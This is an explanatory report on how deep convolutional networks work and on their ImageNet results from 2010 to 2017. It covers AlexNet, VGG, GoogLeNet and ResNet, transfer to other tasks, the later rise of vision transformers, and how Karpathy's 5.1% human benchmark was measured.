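# Deep convolutional networks and the benchmark results of the 2010s in vision, speech and Go, and what they implied for learned reasoning

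## What a convolutional network is, and how the three tasks were scored

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to pick out patterns in data laid out on a grid, such as the pixels of a photograph, the moments of a sound recording or the points of a game board. Researchers were using such programs to read handwritten characters in the 1990s. They became famous between 2012 and 2017, when networks with many layers (hence "deep" learning) matched or passed measured human scores at naming the objects in photographs. In the same years, developers announced systems that transcribed telephone calls as accurately as people, and a program beat the best players of Go, the East Asian board game in which two players surround territory with stones. The speech systems also used networks with a memory, and the Go programs also searched ahead through possible moves.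 The results started an argument about whether a machine that could learn from examples to see, listen and play could learn to reason that way too.

### Weighted sums and training

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function f. The course notes *Neural Networks* (2026) write this as h = f(w·x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b the bias. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 turns inputs of 3 and 1 into a total of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and inputs of 1 and 3 into 2 − 3 − 1 = −2. A common choice for f, the rectifier or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this unit outputs 4 in the first case and 0 in the second.

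That kink at zero is the "nonlinearity". Without it, stacking layers would only produce weighted sums of weighted sums, which a single layer could compute directly.

A new network has random weights, so its outputs are useless. Training adjusts the weights using labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the correct output. For each batch of examples, the program computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs were from the correct ones. It then computes the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch.

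Suppose a network has a single weight, w, which multiplies its input. The weight starts at 1, and an input of 2 should give 6. The network gives 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so w should go up. Raising w by one tenth of the slope's size, to 2.6, brings the output to 5.2 and the squared error down to 0.64. Real networks adjust millions of weights at once. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward sweep from the output to the input, applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer.

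A network with enough weights can fit its training examples perfectly and still do poorly on new ones, which is called overfitting. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes that an AI model wrote at Birchfield's prompting, demonstrates this with code for a network that learns to tell plus signs from circles from only twelve noisy images. The network got all twelve right, but only 72.7% of 150 images it had not trained on. The loss on those 150 fell until the 277th of 400 rounds of training and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Adding twenty flipped or slightly rotated copies of each training image raised the score on the 150 images to 95.3%.

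For this reason researchers train on a training set, compare settings on a validation set, and report the score on a test set used for neither. The ImageNet competition, an annual contest in recognising objects, worked this way. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that from 2012 competitors had 1,281,167 labelled training images and 50,000 validation images. They received another 100,000 test images without labels and sent their predictions to a server for marking. A fixed task like this one, with a fixed test set and scoring rule, is called a benchmark.

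Withholding the labels stops anyone from training on the answers, but it does not make the test images representative of all photographs. The organisers collected the validation and test images together and split them at random, so a good test score is evidence that a system will do well on similar photographs. The score may not hold under distribution shift, when the data a system is later used on differ from its training data.

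### Convolution and pooling

Connecting every pixel to every unit is a wasteful way to process an image. A 32 × 32 greyscale picture has 1,024 pixels, so a layer of 1,024 units that each take in every pixel needs 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights, not counting biases. Such a layer also ignores which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn exactly as well if the pixels of every training image were scrambled in the same way.

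A convolutional layer has a small grid of weights, the filter or kernel, and slides it across the image. At each position, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe it, the layer multiplies each weight by the input value underneath, adds up the products and writes the total into an output grid, the feature map. Here is one worked by hand, on a 5 × 5 patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (10) on the right:

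```
     patch               filter         feature map

0   0  10  10  10      -1   0   1       40  40   0
0   0  10  10  10      -2   0   2       40  40   0
0   0  10  10  10      -1   0   1       40  40   0
0   0  10  10  10
0   0  10  10  10
```

With the filter in the top left corner, its left column lies over zeros, its middle column contributes nothing, and its right column lies over 10s, so the total is 1 × 10 + 2 × 10 + 1 × 10 = 40. One step to the right, the left column still lies over zeros and the right column over 10s, which gives 40 again. After one more step, both outer columns lie over 10s, and the total is 40 − 40 = 0. The feature map is large where dark changes to bright and zero where the brightness is even. This is the Sobel filter, a classic hand-made edge detector. In a convolutional network, gradient descent finds the nine numbers instead, but Birchfield notes that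 the first-layer filters of trained networks often come to resemble such edge detectors.

The feature map is smaller than the patch because the filter has only three positions along each side. For an input of width i, a filter of width k, a step of s and a border of p zeros around the input, Dumoulin and Visin give the number of positions as ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, rounding the fraction down. For the patch above, that is (5 − 3)/1 + 1 = 3. A border one zero wide would raise the number to 5, the width of the patch.

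A 3 × 3 filter has 9 weights however large the image is, compared with the million or so above. But each filter detects only one pattern, so a layer needs many of them. Filters also span all the input channels, so a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image with red, green and blue channels has 27 weights. A layer that turns 64 feature maps into 64 new ones needs 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. Fully connecting the same maps, at 32 × 32 each, would take more than four billion.

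The saving rests on two assumptions: that nearby pixels matter together, so a unit can work on a small patch, and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so one set of weights can serve every position. Birchfield tested the second by training a fully connected network and a convolutional one to tell plus signs from circles, with all the training shapes near the centre of the image and all the test shapes near the corners. Both networks classified every training image correctly, but on the test images the fully connected network scored 73.3% and the convolutional one 100%. This toy problem suits the assumption perfectly, and it illustrates that a convolutional network does not have to learn the assumption when it is true of the data.

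This is less true of Go. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, gave their networks the board as a 19 × 19 image. A group of stones has a different value in the corner than in the centre, because the edges of the board help to enclose territory. A Go network therefore needs information about where the edge lies, which the border of zeros can supply. Relating distant points is also difficult. A unit in a second 3 × 3 layer draws on a 5 × 5 area of the input, and each further layer adds two points to the width, so a single unit can draw on the whole width of the board only after nine layers.

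For sound, the filter slides only along time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, whose filters span three overlapping slices of sound, a little over 40 milliseconds in all. That is long enough to catch the closing of the lips or tongue in a consonant.

Between convolutions, many networks shrink their feature maps by pooling. *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) describes the usual form, in which a 2 × 2 window moves across the map two positions at a time and keeps only the largest number in it, leaving a quarter of the values. If a window holds 1, 40, 0 and 3, the output is 40, and it would still be 40 if the strong response were elsewhere in the window. Pooling therefore makes the detection of a pattern less sensitive to small shifts in its position, but loses some precision about where the pattern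 is. Designers commonly double the number of filters after each pooling step, so later layers have more feature maps at lower resolution.

Most of these ideas were old by 2012. Frank Rosenblatt devised the perceptron, a trainable network with a single layer of adjustable weights, in 1957. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that one such layer cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and funding for neural networks shrank. In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima proposed the neocognitron, a layered network of sliding filters inspired by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of cells in the visual cortex. It learned to read handwritten Japanese characters without labelled examples. David Rumelhart and colleagues popularized backpropagation in 1986, and Yann LeCun combined it with the convolutional design in a series of digit readers. The best known, LeNet-5 of 1998, took in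 32 × 32 images and alternated convolution with pooling before a few fully connected layers. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, used much the same design on a far larger scale.

This report also discusses two other kinds of network. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. The most common type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). A transformer, introduced in 2017, processes each element of its input by directly weighing all the others, however far away they are.

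### Top-5 error, word error rate and Elo rating

Each photograph in the ImageNet competition carried one label out of 1,000, even if it showed several objects. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple, where a system that answers "apple" has not really made a mistake. The organisers therefore let each system list five labels per picture and counted a miss only when the official label was not among them. Top-5 error is the share of test images missed. Top-1 error is stricter and counts only the system's most confident label. If a system lists apple, bowl, strawberry, lemon and fig for the strawberry picture, with apple as its most confident label, it is right under top-5 and wrong under top-1. Five labels picked at random would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

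Russakovsky and colleagues also tried a score that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the competing systems in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error. Because this agreement concerned only rankings of machines, it didn't show whether five tries help a machine as much as they help a person.

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate. A program aligns the system's transcript with a human reference transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections, then counts the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). The word error rate is (S + D + I)/N, where N is the number of words in the reference. If the ten-word reference is "we could meet them at the old station after lunch" and the system produces "we could meet him at old station right after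 lunch", it has substituted "him" for "them", deleted "the" and inserted "right", so the word error rate is 3/10, or 30%. With enough inserted words, the rate can exceed 100%.

The formula gives every error the same weight, so dropping the word "not" counts the same as dropping "the". The word error rate also depends heavily on the recordings, so it means little without the name of the test set. Jurafsky and Martin list rough rates for leading systems around 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on clearly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, 11% on calls between family members, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

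Go has no answer key, so players are rated on their results against each other. The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo designed for chess, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 50%. Silver and colleagues used this scale to compare their program AlphaGo with other Go programs. They equate a gap of 230 points with a 79% chance of winning, and with roughly one rank among strong amateurs. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the multiple is 32, a 79% favourite gains about 7 points by winning and loses about 25 by losing.

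An Elo rating measures a player's strength only relative to the pool of opponents it is based on. Because the rating is a single number, it doesn't show whether a particular opponent has found a weakness in the player.

### Reasoning with symbols

Symbolic reasoning means applying rules to variables, so that the result holds whatever the variables stand for. An old example is the syllogism. If all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C. All whales are mammals and all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air. If all glims are torbs and all torbs are fendles, it still follows that all glims are fendles, even though the words are made up, because the argument depends only on its form.

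Replacing the terms also exposes bad arguments that sound right. Every statement in "All whales are mammals; some mammals live in the sea; therefore some whales live in the sea" is true, but if "whales" is replaced with "cats", the premises stay true and the conclusion becomes false.

Recognising a pattern differs from applying a logical rule. An ImageNet network has 1,000 outputs, one for each category in its training set, and it gives each category a probability based on how closely a photograph resembles the training examples. If the photograph shows an animal from outside those categories, the network still divides its probabilities among them. The rule for syllogisms works for any new noun without adjustment, and under it a conclusion either follows or does not.

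A network might still learn the rule from examples, and people came to dispute whether it could. An ordinary test set would not settle the question. If a network were trained on thousands of syllogisms about animals and tested on more syllogisms about the same animals, it could score well either by applying the rule or by learning which animal words go together. A test that distinguishes the two has to use words that never appeared in training, such as glims and torbs.

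## How convolutional networks came to lead object recognition on ImageNet

The ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017, and a convolutional network won its main task, naming the object in a photograph, every year from 2012 onwards. Russakovsky and colleagues report that by August 2014 the full ImageNet database held 14,197,122 photographs in 21,841 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. The organisers chose 1,000 of these categories for the contest so that none contained another. They replaced some of them in 2011 and again in 2012, then kept the data the same, so the error rates from 2012 onwards are directly comparable and the earlier ones roughly comparable.

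The winners of the first two years used features that people had designed. In 2010 a team led by NEC's American laboratory described small patches of each photograph with SIFT, which records the directions of edges, and with a second method that records texture. It summarized these descriptions as one long list of numbers per photograph. Only the last stage, a classifier that weighed those numbers, learned from the labels. The team's top-5 error was 28.2%. In 2011 a team from Xerox's European research centre won with a richer summary of the patches and the same kind of classifier, reducing the error to 25.8%.

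Most vision researchers thought vision systems had to be designed by hand. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto changed their minds in 2012 with *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which described the network now known as AlexNet. In a prologue to the paper's 2017 reprint, they recall that a leading vision conference had once rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They conclude that, given enough data and computation, learning beats programming at complicated tasks that involve weighing many noisy cues. This description fits seeing very well, but it is much less obvious that it fits logic.

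### AlexNet layer by layer

AlexNet takes a 224 × 224 colour image as input and has eight layers with weights, five convolutional and three fully connected. The sizes below follow from the filter dimensions that Krizhevsky and colleagues give, and the weight counts exclude biases.

| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 × 3, step of 4 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,848 |
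| Convolution 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,200 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 884,736 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,552 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,368 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |

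Each filter in the first layer covers an 11 × 11 patch in three colours, so it has 363 weights, and the layer's 96 filters have 34,848. Pooling follows the first, second and fifth convolutions. The pooling window is three positions wide and moves two at a time, so it reduces 55 positions to (55 − 3)/2 + 1 = 27, then 27 to 13, and 13 to 6. The first fully connected layer therefore receives 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers. Each of its 4,096 units has a separate weight for each number, which makes 37.7 million weights, more than 60% of the network's total of about 61 million (the paper rounds to 60 million).

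The last layer produces 1,000 scores. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

The five convolutional layers hold less than 4% of the weights but account for about 92% of the multiplications, because the network reuses each filter at every position. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of these layers made the results worse, so they matter more than their share of the weights suggests.

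The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor (GPU), a chip built for doing many simple calculations at once, so the researchers put half the filters on each of two GPUs. This is why the second layer's filters in the table span only 48 of the first layer's 96 feature maps. Only units in the third layer and the fully connected layers took input from both GPUs. Training took five to six days.

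### What each device contributed

The paper lists its techniques in order of importance, starting with the rectifier. Older networks mostly used functions such as tanh, which flatten out for large inputs. Their slope there is close to zero, so gradient descent hardly moves the weights. The rectifier keeps a slope of 1 for every positive input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, a four-layer network with rectifiers reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh. The researchers say they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet without rectifiers.

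The network split over two GPUs had a top-1 error 1.7 percentage points lower and a top-5 error 1.2 points lower than a one-GPU network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. These differences measure the benefit of a bigger network.

Local response normalisation divides each unit's output by a quantity that grows with the outputs of neighbouring filters at the same position, so a filter that responds strongly damps the others. It reduced top-1 error by 1.4 percentage points and top-5 error by 1.2. Replacing adjacent 2 × 2 pooling windows with the overlapping windows described above reduced them by another 0.4 and 0.3 points.

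The remaining techniques were meant to reduce overfitting. During training, the program cut random 224 × 224 pieces out of 256 × 256 images and mirrored half of them. By the researchers' count, this multiplied the training set by 2,048, though many of the copies were nearly identical. The program also shifted the colours of each image at random to imitate changes in lighting, which alone reduced the top-1 error by more than one percentage point. During testing, it averaged the network's predictions over ten pieces of each photograph.

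Dropout acts on the first two fully connected layers, which hold about nine tenths of the weights. At each training step, the program sets each unit's output to zero with probability one half, so no unit can rely on any particular other unit being present. At test time all the units are active, and their outputs are halved to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

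Krizhevsky and colleagues give no error figures for dropout or random cropping, saying only that the network overfitted substantially without either one. The gains they did quantify add up to less than three points of top-5 error, if it is fair to add them at all, while AlexNet beat its nearest rival by about ten. Most of the lead must have come from factors they give no separate figures for, namely a large network that learned its own features, a great many labelled photographs, and methods that kept the network from memorising those photographs.

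### Why the 2012 result has two figures

People quote AlexNet's winning top-5 error as either 15.3% or 16.4%, and both are correct. A single network of the design above had an error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five such networks, trained only on the contest's images, lowered this to 16.4%. The team then trained two more networks on the whole ImageNet collection of autumn 2011, about 15 million images, and trained them further on the contest categories. Averaging the predictions of all seven networks gave 15.3%.

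The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%. The fair comparison is with AlexNet's 16.4%, since Russakovsky and colleagues mark its 15.3% entry as using outside data. Either way, the gap is far too big to be luck. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test images thousands of times and, with 99.9% confidence, put AlexNet's error between 16.0% and 16.8% and the runner-up's between 25.7% and 26.7%.

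Other teams followed, and the vast majority of the 24 that entered the 2013 contest used convolutional networks. The previous three contests had attracted 21 teams combined. The 2013 winner, a company called Clarifai, averaged the predictions of several networks and reached a top-5 error rate of 11.7%.

### Smaller filters and cheaper layers

Two networks from 2014 added depth in different ways. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) added layers while keeping the rest of the design fixed. Their networks, called VGG after their group at Oxford, used 3 × 3 filters almost exclusively in place of AlexNet's larger ones.

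A unit in the third of three stacked 3 × 3 layers depends on a 7 × 7 area of the input, the same as a unit in a single layer of 7 × 7 filters. If every layer has C input and C output feature maps, the stack has 3 × 3 × 3 × C² = 27C² weights and the single layer has 7 × 7 × C² = 49C². The stack also applies the rectifier three times instead of once, so it can compute more complicated functions of the same patch. To test this, Simonyan and Zisserman replaced each pair of 3 × 3 layers in one of their networks with a single 5 × 5 layer, and the resulting shallower network had a top-1 error 7 percentage points higher.

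The VGG networks' error fell as depth increased from 11 layers to 19, then levelled off. AlexNet's kind of normalisation did not improve the 11-layer network and used more memory and time, so its benefit in 2012 may have been specific to AlexNet's design. VGG kept the part of AlexNet with the most weights, the first fully connected layer. In the 16-layer version, this layer takes in 7 × 7 × 512 numbers and needs about 103 million of the network's 138 million weights.

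Google's entry, GoogLeNet, beat VGG in the 2014 contest with an error rate of 6.7% to VGG's 7.3%, and it had far fewer weights. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, designed it to use about 1.5 billion multiplications per image so that it could run outside a laboratory. They built it from "Inception modules", each of which runs 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters and a pooling step side by side, then stacks the resulting feature maps into one block for the next module. The different filter sizes are meant to let the network detect small and spread-out patterns at once.

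Large filters need many weights when they take many feature maps as input. Filters of size 1 × 1 can reduce the number of maps first. Each computes a weighted sum across all the maps at each position, so a few such filters can reduce many maps to a few. The first Inception module in GoogLeNet receives 192 maps and has 32 filters of size 5 × 5. Applied directly, these would need 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. GoogLeNet first uses 16 filters of size 1 × 1 to reduce the 192 maps to 16, which takes 3,072 weights, and then applies the 5 × 5 filters to those, which takes 12,800. The total is 15,872 weights, about a tenth as many.

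Szegedy and colleagues also removed the large fully connected layers at the end of the network. GoogLeNet averages each of its last 1,024 feature maps over all positions and passes the averages directly to the 1,000 outputs. This improved top-1 accuracy by about 0.6 points. They say the network has twelve times fewer weights than AlexNet, but their layer-by-layer figures add up to about 7 million, which is closer to nine times fewer.

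Szegedy and colleagues based the Inception design on a theory about how to build sparsely connected networks, but they warn that its success doesn't show the theory was right. They also found that the network's exact dimensions made little difference. GoogLeNet's contest result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, and Simonyan and Zisserman report that a single VGG network was more accurate than a single GoogLeNet.

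### Starting the weights at the right size

When Simonyan and Zisserman started their deeper VGG networks from random weights, training could stall. They worked around this by training the 11-layer network first and copying some of its layers into the deeper ones, and later found that better-chosen random weights would have been enough. Early in 2015, four researchers at Microsoft worked out how to choose the random weights by analysing how the spread of the numbers inside an untrained network changes from one layer to the next (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*).

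Take a unit that adds up n inputs x, each multiplied by a random weight w with an average of zero. Because the weights are independent, the variance of the total y is n times the variance of a single product:

Var(y) = n · Var(w) · E(x²)

Here E(x²) is the average squared input. The inputs are the previous layer's totals, y′, after the rectifier. Those totals are symmetric around zero, so the rectifier wipes out half of them and leaves the other half alone, which makes E(x²) equal to ½Var(y′). Therefore:

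Var(y) = ½ · n · Var(w) · Var(y′)

Each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by ½ · n · Var(w). If this factor is below 1, the signal shrinks exponentially with depth, and if it is above 1, the signal grows exponentially. The factor is exactly 1 when the weights have a standard deviation of √(2/n). Applying the same argument backwards from the output gives an almost identical condition for the gradients.

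With 3 × 3 filters on 512 feature maps, n is 4,608 and the initial weights should have a standard deviation of about 0.021. Common practice was to use 0.01 for every layer. At that value, each such layer multiplies the variance by 0.23, so ten of them shrink it to less than a millionth of its original size. He and colleagues calculated that, in one of the VGG designs, starting at 0.01 made the gradient in the second convolutional layer about 17,000 times too small.

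An earlier initialization method, by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, used the same reasoning but did not account for the rectifier, so it lacked the factor of ½. The difference is small in one layer but compounds over many. Both methods could train a 22-layer network, but at 30 layers training stalled completely with the older method and succeeded with the new one.

The 30-layer network trained, but its top-1 error was 38.6%, against 33.8% for a 14-layer network of similar design. Kaiming He and colleagues therefore made their contest-sized networks wider instead of deeper. They also gave the rectifier a small learned slope for negative inputs, which cut top-1 error by 1.2 points on the 14-layer network. Averaging six networks gave a top-5 error of 4.94%, just under the 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues had measured for one trained person. The reason extra layers could make a network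 worse remained unexplained.

### Residual connections

Later in 2015, the same four researchers took up that puzzle in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). They trained two "plain" networks, simple stacks of mostly 3 × 3 convolutions, on ImageNet. The 18-layer network had a top-1 error of 27.94%, and the 34-layer network had 28.54%.

The 34-layer network did worse than the 18-layer one even on its training images, all the way through training, so overfitting could not explain the gap. A 34-layer network can match an 18-layer one exactly if it copies the 18 trained layers and its other 16 layers pass their input on unchanged. A good solution therefore existed, but gradient descent wasn't finding it. The signal did not appear to be fading either. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs during training to keep their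 spread steady, and the measured gradients were of a healthy size. Training for three times as long did not solve the problem.

Their remedy was to make "pass the input on unchanged" easy to learn. In a residual network, or ResNet, a shortcut carries the input x of each pair of layers around them and adds it to their output F(x), so the block computes

y = F(x) + x

If a block's best output is its input x unchanged, a plain pair of layers must find weights that reproduce x exactly through a rectifier, whereas a residual block only has to push its weights towards zero. If the best output is x plus a small correction, the residual block learns just the correction (the "residual"). The shortcut has no weights and requires one addition per number.

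| Top-1 error on ImageNet validation images | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The plain and residual networks of each depth have exactly the same number of weights, so this is about as clean as such comparisons get. At 18 layers the shortcut sped up training and changed little else. Without it, the 34-layer network did worse than the 18-layer one, but with it the deeper network did better. Top-1 error kept falling with more depth, to 22.85% at 50 layers, 21.75% at 101 and 21.43% at 152, and the 152-layer network still needed fewer multiplications than VGG. The averaged predictions of six residual networks of different depths won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

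Residual networks could still be made too deep. On the 50,000 small training images of CIFAR-10, a residual network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty to less than 0.1% training error, but its test error was 7.93%, against 6.43% for one with 110 layers. He and colleagues attributed the difference to overfitting. They did not explain why plain networks get worse as layers are added, but guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly. They also found that layer outputs were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, which gave some support to the idea that residual blocks make only small changes. Residual connections nevertheless spread well beyond photographs, including to speech recognisers.

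### The winners, 2010 to 2017

| Year | Winner | Approach | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto | 8-layer convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 22-layer Inception network | 6.7% |
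| 2015 | ResNet, Microsoft | Residual networks, up to 152 layers | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen, China | Mix of Inception and residual networks | 2.99% |
| 2017 | SENet, Momenta and Oxford | Residual networks with reweighted feature maps | 2.25% |

All of these figures are for entries that used only the supplied training data, and all the entries from 2012 on averaged the predictions of several networks. The 2016 team mostly combined existing designs. The 2017 winners added a small side branch to each block, which averages every feature map over the whole image and uses the averages to scale each map. The organisers then ended the contest.

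Accuracy varied a lot between categories. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result for each category by any entry from 2012 to 2014. On this measure, 121 categories, such as "red fox", had perfect scores, while the worst had only 59% of images right. The hard categories included "hook" and "water bottle", whose objects are shiny or see-through, and "restaurant", whose images vary widely.

### Reusing ImageNet features

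Networks trained for the contest proved useful beyond its 1,000 categories, and the contest might have stayed a curiosity if they had not. Researchers soon found that they could remove a trained network's last layer and use the rest for other tasks. One way is to keep the weights fixed and train a simple classifier on the outputs of the remaining layers. The other, fine-tuning, starts from the ImageNet weights and continues training on the new task.

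In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus tested whether features learned on ImageNet help a network classify other images. They used Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, with 60 training images per category. A convolutional network trained from random weights got 38.8% right. A network of the same design got 74.2% when they kept the features it had learned on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer. A year later, Simonyan and Zisserman found that VGG features, with a simple classifier on top and no fine-tuning, matched or beat the best results on several other image collections.

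Better ImageNet networks also made better starting points for object detection, in which a program must name every object and draw a box around it. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. Kaiming He and colleagues took a standard detector and replaced its VGG network with a 101-layer ResNet. The score rose from 21.2 to 27.2 on COCO, which contains cluttered everyday scenes, and from 73.2 to 76.4 on the older PASCAL VOC 2007 test, which scores boxes more leniently. Both networks had started from ImageNet weights, so the comparison shows that a better design carries over to detection, but not how much ImageNet training itself helped.

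The detection task of the ImageNet contest comes closer to isolating the effect of extra training data. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, one team's detector scored 19.6 when trained on the detection images alone and 20.9 when the team added the classification images. The same addition raised another team's score from 32.0 to 35.4. These gains were useful but small beside the 5.7 points that the second team gained in a year by improving its method on the same data.

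Later studies found tasks where pretraining on ImageNet hardly mattered. In 2018 Kaiming He, Ross Girshick and Piotr Dollár trained COCO detectors from random weights and matched the accuracy of pretrained ones by training for longer, even with only a tenth of COCO's training images. In the same year Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le compared 16 networks on 12 image datasets. After fine-tuning, a network's accuracy on these datasets had a correlation of 0.96 with its ImageNet accuracy, but pretraining gave almost no advantage over random weights on the two that require identifying the exact model of a car or an aircraft. Maithra Raghu and colleagues reported much the same in 2019 for large collections of medical images, where small networks trained from scratch performed about as well as pretrained ImageNet designs.

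Pretraining on ImageNet seems to help most when labelled images are few and the new pictures resemble ImageNet's, and least when the new task has plenty of its own data or depends on details that weren't needed to tell ImageNet's categories apart. The pretrained network carries over a good description of how everyday photographs look, which is a form of generality, though a narrower one than the early enthusiasm suggested.

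### Convolutional networks and transformers

Convolutional networks dominated object recognition until 2020, when Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied a transformer directly to images. Their vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, turns each square into a list of numbers, and combines information from all the squares in every layer. Squares in opposite corners can therefore affect each other within a single layer, while a convolutional network would need many layers to connect them.

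Apart from cutting the image into patches, the vision transformer has almost none of the assumptions about images that are built into convolution, and has to learn them from data. Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, it was a few points less accurate than residual networks of similar size. When the Google team pretrained it on 300 million images, it overtook them, with a top-1 accuracy of 88.6% on ImageNet.

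Convolutional networks remained competitive after that result, though it had persuaded many people that convolution was finished. In 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues modernised a ResNet step by step, borrowing training methods and proportions from transformers but keeping the convolutions. Their network, ConvNeXt, reached 87.8% and performed about as well as the leading transformers of similar size. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They reached 90.4%, comparable to vision transformers trained with a similar amount of computing. Much of the transformer's apparent lead had come from more data and better training.

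By 2025 convolutional networks and transformers were used for different tasks, with considerable overlap. The largest general-purpose image networks were transformers. Meta's DINOv3, a vision transformer released in August 2025, has about seven billion weights and was trained without labels on 1.7 billion images. Transformers are also convenient for systems that handle images and text together, because an image cut into patches can enter a language model in much the same form as words. Google's Gemma 3, also released in 2025, processes images this way.

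Convolution is still used where computing power is limited. In 2025, Meta released small ConvNeXt networks for such settings, trained to imitate its large DINOv3 model. Apple's FastVLM, from the same year, uses convolutional layers to shrink a high-resolution image before transformer layers process it, so the language model has fewer patches to process and can start its answer sooner. Even a pure vision transformer usually begins with a convolution, because cutting an image into 16 × 16 squares and applying the same weights to each is equivalent to moving a 16 × 16 filter 16 pixels at a time.

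## What human-level performance on ImageNet measured

Early in 2015, Microsoft reported a 4.94% error rate on ImageNet, just below the 5.1% of one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. People soon retold the result as a claim about machines and humans in general, though it compared six networks with one man on one list of categories.

### How Karpathy scored 5.1%

People supplied ImageNet's labels, but a person can still get them wrong because, as Karpathy (2014) explains in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, labelling the images was a different task from classifying them. To collect pictures of Border terriers, for example, the organisers searched the web for the name and paid online workers to say whether each result showed one. Classifying an image in the contest means choosing among 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which are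 breeds of dog.

Russakovsky and colleagues describe the web page that Karpathy built for the test, which showed one photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with related categories next to each other and 13 example pictures for each. The labeller could scroll or search the list before clicking on five categories. Untrained labellers most often went wrong because they did not know the right category was on the list.

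Karpathy considered hiring online workers and then undergraduates before gathering the experts in the lab to label images. Their error rates were still 13–15%, even after Karpathy used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list of categories to about 100. Karpathy ended up doing most of the work alone, practising on 500 validation images and then labelling 1,500 test images at about one a minute. Many took seconds, but some images of dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes.

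GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, missed 6.8% of the same 1,500 images and Karpathy missed 5.1%. Both were right on 1,352 images and wrong on 30. Of the 118 on which they differed, Karpathy was right on 72 and GoogLeNet on 46. If the two were equally good, a split at least this lopsided in Karpathy's favour would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so his lead was probably real.

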